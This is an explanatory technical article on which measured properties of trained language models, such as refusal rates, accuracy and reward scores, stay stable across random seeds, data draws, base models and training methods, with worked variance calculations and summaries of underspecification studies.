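# Which measured properties of trained AI systems hold across training settings, which vary, and which can be reported as settled

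## Training settings, measured quantities and what robustness means

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Training shapes its behaviour by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the output fits a set of examples or earns high scores. Researchers then measure that behaviour, for example by counting how often the model refuses harmful requests or how many exam questions it gets right. Each measurement describes one trained model, but people usually draw claims from it about something more general, such as the training method or the data. A second model trained in almost the same way may well give a different result.

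In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained an existing model to reason in Greek. They ran the training three times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. All three scored 1.00 on a measure of how far the written reasoning was in Greek. These runs therefore support a fairly firm claim about the language of the reasoning, but only a loose one about accuracy.

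A run's training configuration is everything the developer fixes before it starts: base model, data, method, hyperparameters, seed, hardware and software. A study is usually about one or two of these, but every run needs the others, and they affect the results too.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, a network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "post-training" for the refinement that follows. People also use "base model" for whatever model a later stage starts from, even one that has already had some post-training. Comparing training runs requires this wider sense.

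Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically prompts with good answers, which the model learns to imitate.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a person or another model preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method of that name (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO uses a fixed copy of the starting model as a reference to keep the new model from drifting far from it.

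In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to each question and weights each answer by its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four score the same, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Because GRPO learns only by comparing answers within a group, it often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes.

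The scores can come from a program, such as a unit test on generated code, or from a learned judge, a distinction that Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, uses to sort post-training methods. The usual learned judge is a reward model: a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, r, for an answer to a given prompt. It learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula:

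P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights until the formula assigns high probability to the preferences in the data. Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes none of the probabilities. Comparison data therefore determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues note. Two reward models can agree on every comparison even if one scores an answer 3 and the other scores it 103.

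Many fine-tuning experiments leave the original weights unchanged. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes them and trains a small add-on beside them. A layer that multiplied its input x by a matrix W₀ now computes W₀x + BAx, and training changes only the thin matrices A and B. The developer chooses their inner width, called the rank. A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of the large language model GPT-3, has 151 million entries, while a rank-4 add-on has about 98,000. B starts at zero, so every run starts out behaving exactly like the base model. But A starts at random values, which determine the directions the first updates can take, so two LoRA runs with different seeds begin to diverge at the first step.

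### What can change between two runs

Two runs can differ in any part of the configuration. From the smallest change to the largest:

1. Hardware nondeterminism. Processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Two runs with every setting equal, seed included, can still drift apart.
2. The seed. It fixes the initial values of new weights and the order of the training examples. In reinforcement learning it can also affect which answers the model samples, and so what it trains on next.
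3. The data draw, meaning the particular sample of training examples out of those the same procedure could have produced. A new procedure for collecting or filtering data is a larger change than a new draw.
4. Hyperparameters, the numbers a developer sets and training does not learn, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the batch size (how many examples go into one adjustment) and the number of epochs (passes over the data). The GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* used a learning rate of 0.000001, a batch of 1,024 and 64 answers per question.
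5. The method. *DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO as versions of one update rule, which differ in where the answers come from, what scores them and how strongly each one counts.
6. The base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with the same preference data and settings. The Llama versions leaned towards words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and the Gemma versions towards words about relationships, such as "love" and "friendship".

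The word "seed" can mean different things in different code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which studied models that take images as well as text, the seed controlled the initial weights but not the shuffling of the data, so the examples came in the same order for all three seeds. Comparing those seeds therefore misses any variation caused by data order. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had found that data order contributes about as much to the spread of results as initial weights do.

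The variation from new initial weights and the variation from a new data order do not simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five small pretraining runs in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss, the model's prediction error, was 0.0076 with new initial weights, 0.0072 with a new data order and 0.0082 with both. If the two contributions were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, but *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found a similar pattern. In its language-modelling test, new initial weights alone produced as much spread as all sources of randomness together. One small disturbance seems to be enough to produce most of the variation.

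The list above ranks changes by how much of the configuration they touch, which is a poor guide to how far the results will move. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave a set of 1-billion-parameter base models the same safety training, then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 prompts that try to get around such training. For models built on one main pretraining corpus, the per-prompt rates of two models correlated at 0.985 when the post-training seed changed and at 0.814 when the pretraining seed changed. The team also pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, so that only hardware, software and rounding could differ, and the correlation was 0.844. Rounding noise during pretraining therefore changed these rates far more than a new post-training seed did, so the description of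 a change has to include the stage at which it enters.

A quantity is robust when it stays the same, within a stated margin, under a named change in the training configuration. For example, "the refusal rate stays within 3 points under a new post-training seed" is a testable claim, though it doesn't cover a new base model. "The refusal rate is robust" is too vague to test because it specifies neither the change nor the margin. A result should be called settled only if there is evidence that it is robust to the changes that matter for the claim, an independent group has replicated it, and its limits are stated.

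### Five kinds of quantity

It also matters what kind of number has to stay the same.

| Kind | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The value of one quantity for one model | The model refuses 70% of harmful requests |
| Contrast | The difference between two conditions, with its sign and size | Recipe B raises refusals by 10 points over recipe A |
| Ordering | The ranking of several conditions or models | B refuses most, then A, then C |
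| Item profile | One model's results prompt by prompt | Which of the 1,000 requests the model refuses |
| Fitted relation | A curve or exponent estimated from many results | Error falls as a power of the amount of data |

The difference between two conditions can hold across training settings even when the measured value in each condition changes, as long as both values shift by the same amount. Across reward models, only differences between scores for answers to the same prompt can be compared, because the level of a raw score has no common meaning from one model to another.

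An ordering ignores the size of the gaps between results, so it is robust only when the gaps are wide. Chang and colleagues studied 25 pretraining corpora, with six models for each. When they compared one model from each of two corpora, the order of the two models' failure-to-refuse rates contradicted the order of the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons. The corpora differed by only a few points on average, about as much as a single model differs from the mean of its own corpus.

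A model's answers to individual questions can change between training runs even when its average score barely does. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) illustrates the extreme case with two models that both score 60% but agree on only 20% of the questions. The differences it measured were smaller. Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, with five seeds on a set of yes/no questions. Average accuracy was 85%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point (the paper labels this "variance", but its formula includes the square root), yet pairs of these models gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. Such disagreement is one sign of underspecification, where a training procedure can return many models that score alike on held-out data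 but differ elsewhere.

Chang and colleagues found nearly the opposite for a change of corpus, which considerably affected how often a model failed but had little effect on which prompts it failed on. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance in the average failure rate (interval 12% to 70%), the largest share of any source. Across all 25 corpora, a new pretraining seed lowered the correlation between item profiles from 0.984 to 0.811, and changing the corpus as well lowered it only to 0.779. None of these models has more than 1 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to commercial systems.

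The exponent of a fitted curve can vary less across seeds than the individual measurements do. Suppose the curve has the form y = a·x^b, where x is, for example, the number of training examples and y is an error rate. If a new seed multiplies every error rate by the same factor, a changes but b does not. If the seed affects results on small datasets more than on large ones, b may change too. One run per point is not enough to distinguish these cases.

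Some quantities look stable only because they are already at the limit of their scale. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge this about their Greek measure, which was at its maximum in all three runs. They give more weight to the length of the reasoning, which could have risen or fallen but stayed between 132 and 152 words.

### Training variance and sampling error

Two different kinds of uncertainty surround a measured level. Sampling error comes from testing one fixed model on finitely many prompts and responses. Training variance is the spread of the result across models trained again under the same recipe. For a percentage p measured once on each of n prompts, the variance of a reported score is roughly

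training variance + p(1 − p)/n

At a refusal rate of 70%, the sampling term corresponds to a standard error of 1.4 points with 1,000 prompts and 0.5 points with 10,000. Adding prompts does not reduce the other term, training variance. Measuring it requires more training runs, so error bars computed from a single model leave it out. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of their 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and judged the training variance to be roughly twice as large, which meant that every difference between recipes they had been interpreting was smaller than the gap between two seeds.

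The ratio of training variance to sampling error differs between experiments, so neither can be inferred from the other. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which covers adapting vision-language models from a few examples, reports that scores varied by at most 0.51 points across three tests of the same trained model, while retraining with new seeds gave standard deviations of 12 to 43% of the average score. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), on competition mathematics, reports a spread of 0.3 points across three training runs and 0.2 to 1.2 points across repeated tests of fixed models.

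Both repeated tests kept the questions fixed and varied only the random choices the model makes while writing an answer, so they capture only part of the sampling error. The rest comes from the choice of questions. On a set of 30 problems with scores around 45%, that choice could add a standard error of up to 9 points, even if repeated tests give similar scores. The ±3.4 points in Kirouane and Petrocheilos reflects error from the choice of questions, since their models answered without random sampling.

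### A worked example

Suppose a developer has three base models, pretrained on the same data with different seeds, and applies two safety recipes to each. The refusal rates below are invented.

| Base model | Recipe A | Recipe B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| 2 | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| 3 | 64% | 74% | 10 points |

The levels range over 12 points for A and 11 points for B. The paired differences are 10, 9 and 10. Base model 2 leads to more refusals than base model 3 whichever recipe follows, and subtraction removes what the two runs in a pair have in common. In general,

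variance of (B − A) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Here the standard deviations are 6.0 points for A, 5.5 for B and only 0.6 for their difference, because the covariance is almost as large as it can be.

With one run of each recipe, both on base model 1, the developer would have seen 70% and 80%. The developer could then have said that this B model refuses about 10 points more than this A model, give or take sampling error, but could not have drawn a conclusion about the recipes, because one pair of runs doesn't show how much the next pair might differ. The 10-point difference happens to be right. The 70% level would have been a worse guide, since the next two runs of recipe A were 6 points above it and 6 points below.

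An unpaired comparison can give the wrong sign for the difference between recipes. The refusal rate is 76% in A's second run and 74% in B's third, so comparing those two runs makes recipe B appear to lower refusals by 2 points. A larger test would make this wrong conclusion look more certain. With 10,000 prompts per model, and treating the two tests as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.2 to −0.8 points. That interval is correct for those two models but has the wrong sign for the recipes. The nine possible comparisons of one A run with one B run give differences from −2 to 21 points.

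Having all six runs does not help much if the analysis ignores the pairs: the average difference is 9.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 23. With the pairs, the interval is about 8 to 11. (Variance components, the shares of the total spread that come from each source, put the same idea in a more general form.)

The runs in a pair must share something that affects both results, though, and a shared seed number may not be enough. When Chang and colleagues pretrained models that shared only their initial weights, or only their data order, the item profiles of the finished models correlated no more closely than those of models that shared neither. In the invented example, both recipes start from the same finished base model, which is a much stronger link. The three base models differ only in their pretraining seed, so the 10-point contrast has so far been shown to be robust only to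 a change of that seed. A base model of another size or from another developer could give a different contrast.

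## Why models with equal scores can behave differently

Developers usually judge a trained model by its score on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. The score limits how the model can behave on similar inputs but gives little information about its behavior on other kinds of input, where many models with the same score can differ. The random seed, or some other choice that nobody considers important, determines which of these models the developer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification and identify it as a key reason why models behave badly in real use.

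The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is an epidemic forecast. A standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate b and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate b − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. In an invented example, b = 0.3 with D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does b = 0.7 with D = 2. Both fit the early data equally well, but at the peak, 30% of the population is ill at once with the ten-day infectious period and less than 5% with the two-day period. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

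Neural networks with more adjustable weights than training examples have the same problem, since many settings of the weights fit the data. The team analysed a simplified network of this kind, in which the first layer is random and only the second layer learns. In the limit of large size, two such networks with different random first layers have the same error on ordinary data. But a small shift of the inputs, chosen for either network, can triple that network's error while hardly affecting the other's.

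Underspecification differs from a mismatch between training and deployment data because it produces flaws that vary from run to run. D'Amour and colleagues cite a mismatch in which a skin-cancer classifier relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. Because the ink predicts cancer in the training images, the best-scoring model uses it, and retraining with a new seed should reproduce the flaw. Retraining can therefore help distinguish the two causes, although one pipeline can have both.

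### Two experiments with stress tests

A stress test measures performance on a requirement that the ordinary held-out score doesn't cover. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The team also fine-tuned a larger classifier 30 times from one pretrained checkpoint (a saved set of weights). Even with this shared starting point, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

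Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would do well on distorted ones, as every 95% interval for the correlation included zero. But the copies may have differed too little in ordinary accuracy for any correlation to show. In a permutation test, their differences on ordinary photographs were no larger than randomly scattered errors would often produce (p = 0.20). *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates chance differences due to the choice of test examples from real differences between runs. In 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base, an older language model, on one small dataset, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points for unlimited test data.

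In the other experiment, on gender stereotypes, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person named by profession or to someone else, but the wording made the correct answer clear whatever the pronoun's gender. For each model, the team measured how much changing the pronoun's gender changed the answer, and correlated this effect across professions with the share of women in each profession. A model that ignored gender would show no effect. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, a slightly wider range than earlier work had found between different types of model (0.31 to 0.55). They were almost unrelated to accuracy (rank correlation 0.08, interval −0.13 to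 0.28).

Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations. If the paper's F statistic of 7.9 is the standard one, about a quarter of the variance was between pretraining runs and the rest was between fine-tuning runs. This estimate is rough because there were only five pretraining runs. On a separate stereotype benchmark, the five pretrained models differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard. A ranking based on one model of each type could easily change with the pretraining seed.

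### Equal accuracy, different answers

Models with equal accuracy can also disagree on ordinary test data. Marx and colleagues studied this in 2019 as "predictive multiplicity". Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, distinguish it from underspecification, a term they use for different behaviour on data unlike the training data.

Accuracy puts only loose bounds on disagreement. If each question has two possible answers, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so

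disagreement = error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × share of questions both get wrong

If two models are each 80% accurate, the share of questions on which they disagree (one right, one wrong) is 20% + 20% minus twice the share that both get wrong. They never disagree if they fail on the same questions, and they disagree on 40% of questions if they have no errors in common. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions and they disagree on 32%.

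Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint seem to make the same errors much more often than they would if their errors were independent. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times, changing only the data order and the initial weights of the final layer. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. If their errors were independent, two such models would disagree on at least 27% of the questions (2 × 0.84 × 0.16), but the average pair disagreed on only 6.9%. All 100 models answered the same 6,526 of the 9,815 questions correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

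Even a small rate of disagreement can matter to the people a model makes decisions about, since a loan application could succeed under one seed and fail under another. Black and colleagues responded with selective ensembles, groups of models that give no decision when their predictions are too uncertain. The reasons for a decision can vary too. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on financial data with 1,000 different sets of initial weights. Networks with similar accuracy could differ in which inputs most affected the prediction for the same person. Combining several networks made the explanations more consistent.

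### What comparisons leave open in a reward model

Comparison data determine reward scores only up to a constant for each prompt. If response a beats response b on prompt x, the Bradley-Terry loss is −log sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. Adding c(x), any function of the prompt alone, to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. This shift may be +5 for a question about cooking and −3 for a question about medicine. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show which response is better, and two reward models' average raw scores over a set of prompts are not comparable.

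Comparisons determine the difference between the scores of two responses to one prompt only if they link those responses, directly or through others. Suppose people compare a with b and d with e, but never compare a or b with d or e. Adding 10 to the scores of both a and b leaves the loss unchanged, so these comparisons do not determine whether a should score above d. A neural network will still score both, based on what it learned from other prompts and on its base model. Comparisons can also fail to determine how far apart two linked scores should be. If a wins every comparison with b, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the final gap depends on settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. Reward models should therefore disagree most on kinds of response that the comparisons rarely cover.

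### Why the base model persists through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) the same probability for the starting model. Researchers call such a set of probabilities a policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the trained model's responses. For each prompt, training then aims to maximise

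average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Rearranging turns this objective into a constant minus (1/β) × KL(π, π\*), where

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty itself, so their version has exp(r/β).)

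Dividing the optimal probabilities of two responses removes Z(x):

π\*(a|x) / π\*(b|x) = [π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x)] × exp(β [r(x, a) − r(x, b)])

Training multiplies the base model's odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on their reward difference and β. A response with zero probability in the base model keeps zero probability, and an unlikely response needs a large reward advantage to become common. The shift c(x), which depends only on the prompt, cancels in the reward difference, so it does not affect the optimal policy. It also cancels in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.

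Suppose two base models refuse a certain prompt with probabilities of 20% and 50%, and otherwise answer it. Their odds of refusing are 0.25 and 1. If the reward multiplies both odds by 16, they become 4 and 16, and the refusal probabilities become 80% and 94%. The gap between the models shrinks from 30 percentage points to 14, but the ratio of their odds remains 4. Training raises the refusal rate by 60 points in one model and 44 in the other, though it adds the same amount to the log-odds in both. The difference between two training recipes may therefore be the same across base models in log-odds but vary in percentage points.

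The optimum is unique, so the seed would not affect a run that reached it. But real runs stop after a limited number of steps, learn from sampled responses and use one set of weights for all prompts, so they can produce different models. The formula also applies only to prompts on which the model trains. The base model's influence may be even stronger than the formula implies, because a response that the base model almost never produces may never be sampled and rewarded. The reward model can add a further influence, because it has its own base model and can inherit value biases from it, as Christian and colleagues found.

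### Why fine-tuning runs may stay close together

Supervised fine-tuning usually has no explicit penalty of this kind. Models trained with different seeds may still behave alike if every run from one checkpoint ends in the same low-loss region of the loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the weights).

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested this by blending the weights of two trained networks, W₁ and W₂. They measured the error of the network with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ at 30 values of α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two original networks. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero, which the team took to mean up to 2 points.

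Researchers made two copies of an image network at various points in training, then finished training each copy with a different data order and different random changes to the images. When they made the copies before any training, blending the two trained copies' weights raised the error to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network. Copies made later could be blended with little or no rise in error. This began 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20, a small network, and 20% of the way for ResNet-50. Later copies have less training left, but shorter separate training does not explain the result, because it stayed the same when the later copies were given a full-length training run in the two networks tested.

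Fine-tuning starts well after such a point. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Models trained from scratch had barriers between them, even when they started from identical random weights. On a set of clip-art images, the distance between the weights of two fine-tuned models was 178, compared with 822 for two models trained from scratch. The difference was much smaller on chest X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255. The fine-tuned models also made more similar mistakes than the models trained from scratch.

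Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, show a similar contrast. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that transformers trained after resetting all their weights were linearly connected on small datasets, but not on ImageNet or on larger text collections such as WikiText-103. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes much stronger connectivity between models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights little. This would explain why, in the refusal study by Chang and colleagues, a new pretraining seed changed item profiles much more than a new post-training seed.

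Two models can behave identically even when a barrier separates them. Renumbering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged but moves its weights to another place in the landscape. *BUMP* (2026) describes how researchers connected some separately trained networks by first matching up their neurons. Models whose weights are close together can also behave differently. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that larger language models can undergo larger random changes to their weights with almost no loss of performance. But performance fell sharply when the weights moved in the worst-case directions, and adversarial fine-tuning moved them in nearly those directions.

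### Exceptions from a single checkpoint

Models that start from the same checkpoint can still behave very differently. McCoy and colleagues tested 100 such BERT models on sentence pairs that models get wrong if they rely on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, although accuracy on the ordinary test varied by only 1.2 points.

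In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) grouped those same 100 models by the largest loss barrier on any part of the line between each pair. Substantial barriers separated a cluster of 12 models from the other 88. On test pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer, the small cluster averaged 9.6% accuracy and the large one 30.1%, although their ordinary accuracies were 83.9% and 84.4%. Matching up the models' neurons did not remove the barriers, though the method may have missed a suitable match.

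The regions account for only part of the variation, however. Within the large cluster, accuracy on these pairs had a standard deviation of 11 points, so even models in one region can generalise quite differently. The reported means and standard deviations imply that cluster membership explains about 30% of the variance across the 100 models. The other tasks provide weaker evidence. On recognising paraphrases, the clusters differed by only 1.2 points on the stress test. On judging grammar, one of the 48 models stood apart, and it did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

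Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can also differ in their ordinary scores. In the experiment with 1,000 fine-tuning runs per model, the estimated standard deviation of scores across runs on unlimited test data was 2.08 points for BERT-large, ten times that for BERT-base.

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, offers an explanation for such exceptions. It calls training path-dependent if random details such as data order and initial weights affect the outcome, and path-independent if they make little difference. It hypothesizes that longer pretraining makes one set of features stand out, so that every fine-tuning run uses it. If so, fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA, which is smaller than GPT-3 but was trained for longer, may give more consistent results than fine-tuning GPT-3.

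Part of the evidence for this hypothesis is RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but longer pretraining. The post describes RoBERTa's fine-tuned versions as linearly connected, but Juneja and colleagues found barriers between them about as large as BERT's, though no clear clusters. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and hyperparameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the length of pretraining. The fine-tuning method matters too, since BERT's barriers shrank considerably when Juneja and colleagues trained its final layer before the rest of the network.

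### Predictions that later experiments can check

These arguments lead to different expectations about how much models fine-tuned with different seeds will differ. Underspecification allows large differences wherever the training data do not constrain behaviour, while shared starting weights should keep those differences small. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger in current language models, and most of the evidence above comes from far smaller classifiers. The predictions below are specific enough for experiments to disprove.

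| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A new fine-tuning seed changes stress-test levels more than ordinary test levels | Similar spreads on both, after allowing for sampling error |
| Two models fine-tuned from one base disagree on some questions, but on far fewer than independent errors would produce | Disagreement close to the rate for independent errors |
| A new pretraining seed changes item profiles more than a new fine-tuning seed | Equal or larger changes from the fine-tuning seed |
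| Reward models trained on the same comparisons agree better on score differences within a prompt than on raw scores | Equally good agreement on raw scores |
| After KL-penalised training, a contrast between recipes varies less across base models in log-odds than in percentage points | Log-odds contrasts that change sign or vary widely between base models |
| Longer pretraining reduces the spread between fine-tuning seeds | The same spread from early and late checkpoints of one pretraining run |

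## How robustness to training settings is tested

Researchers check predictions like these by training a model several times and deliberately changing part of the configuration. The experiment's design determines which sources of variation they can tell apart, and the number of runs largely determines how small a difference they can detect.

### Splitting variation into its sources

A variance-components model treats the result of a run as the sum of an average and several chance effects:

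result = mean + data draw + seed + residual run-to-run variation + evaluation

Each chance effect averages to zero over many runs. If the effects are independent, the total variance of the results is the sum of their variances, so each effect accounts for a share of it.

Researchers can estimate these shares from a crossed grid, in which they train every data draw with every seed. In the invented example below, nine runs give these refusal rates, in percent:

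| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Draw 2 | 66 | 73 | 71 | 70 |
| Draw 3 | 77 | 78 | 85 | 80 |
| Average | 68 | 70 | 72 | 70 |

If draws and seeds had only separate effects that add together, each result would equal its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. For draw 1 with seed 1, that is 60 + 68 − 70 = 58. The actual result is 61, so the residual is 3. The squares of the nine residuals add up to 42, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives a residual variance of 10.5.

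The three seed averages (68, 70 and 72) have a variance of 4. But each is an average of three runs, so residual variation alone would give them a variance of 10.5/3 = 3.5, which leaves only 0.5 for the seed. The same subtraction for the data draws gives 100 − 3.5 = 96.5. The data draw accounts for 90% of the total variance, the residual for 10% and the seed for less than 1%. The subtraction can by chance give a negative number, which researchers usually report as zero.

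Each model in the example is tested only once, so the residual also contains the evaluation variance. Testing each model again would separate the evaluation variance from the rest of the residual, because repeated tests of one fixed model can differ only through evaluation.

The seed term covers only the tendency of a seed to raise or lower results on every data draw. If seed 1 does well with one draw and badly with another, the residual includes that variation, along with hardware nondeterminism. Changing the seed on the same data therefore changes both terms, and in the example the standard deviation of such runs would be √(0.5 + 10.5) = 3.3 points, not the 0.7 points from the seed term alone.

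Repeating a run with the same draw and the same seed isolates the nondeterminism. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, did this with very small networks on one laptop processor and got weights that were identical to the last bit. Systems that depend on outside services are less repeatable. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports eight runs of a search program that calls an outside provider's language model. With the same search seed and starting samples, the runs solved between 63.3 and 68.3 of 120 tasks, and scores differed between runs on 23 of the tasks.

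A full grid takes a lot of computation, and researchers don't need one if they want an overall error bar rather than a breakdown by source. They can instead change the seed, data order and data split together in every run. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Bouthillier and colleagues found in 2021 that this gave nearly the same estimate as controlling each source separately, with about 51 times less computation.

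### A grid of data draws and seeds

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, applied a crossed grid to a computer-use agent, a model that clicks or types in response to screenshots. The 35-billion-parameter agent worked on copies of commercial websites and made a characteristic mistake on each. On the copy of Fiverr, for example, it placed the right order and then kept clicking. A second model identified the correct action at such moments, and the researchers fine-tuned the agent to take it. They then measured how often the agent took the correct action on screens from new attempts at the task.

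For three of these mistakes, they collected three separate batches of training data and trained on each batch with eight random seeds. The shares below are calculated from the standard deviations they report.

| Action to learn | Average success | Data draw | Seed | Residual | Test screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after ordering (Fiverr) | 0.79 | 16% | 8% | 53% | 23% |
| Click the right form field (Shopify) | 0.72 | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
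| Click a small filter button (Indeed) | 0.29 | 48% | 10% | 34% | 7% |

Retesting the same trained agent gave the same results, so the evaluation term was zero. Variation from the choice of test screens is listed in a separate column.

Sahu and Pandey conclude that developers should control the data draw before the seed, and that a new seed is never the main source of variation. The advice about data fits the hardest setting, but the claim about seeds depends on a narrow seed term that excludes residual variation. On the filter button, the standard deviation was 0.12 for the seed and 0.22 for the residual. Combining the two, retraining on the same batch of data would still give a standard deviation of about 0.25, almost the same as the 0.26 from the data draw.

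Success on the filter button may also have two peaks, since the results of ten runs clustered around 0.09 and 0.80. If this pattern is real, the average of about 0.5 is a result few runs produce, and the standard deviation is a poor guide to the risk of failure. A dip test, which checks for more than one peak, gave a p-value of 0.07. Sahu and Pandey say this rejects a single peak, but it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A comparison of fitted curves favoured two peaks more clearly, though ten runs in one setting are too few to settle the question.

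The measured variation between runs depends partly on how researchers sample the training data. When Sahu and Pandey took different subsets of a single batch instead of collecting new batches, the standard deviation on the filter button fell from 0.36 to 0.18. None of the 24 runs on these subsets scored below 0.10, compared with 3 of the 10 runs on separately collected data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes five fine-tuning runs on documents resampled from one generated pool. Such runs measure the effect of selecting different documents from that pool, but generating a new pool could add variation.

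The percentages from the grid are rough. With only three data draws, even if the effects were normally distributed, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between draws would run from about half the estimate to six times it. The test sets contained 9 to 34 screens, and the full grid covered only one agent. The study is a preprint by two authors at technology companies, and outsiders cannot repeat it exactly because the website copies and the training system are proprietary.

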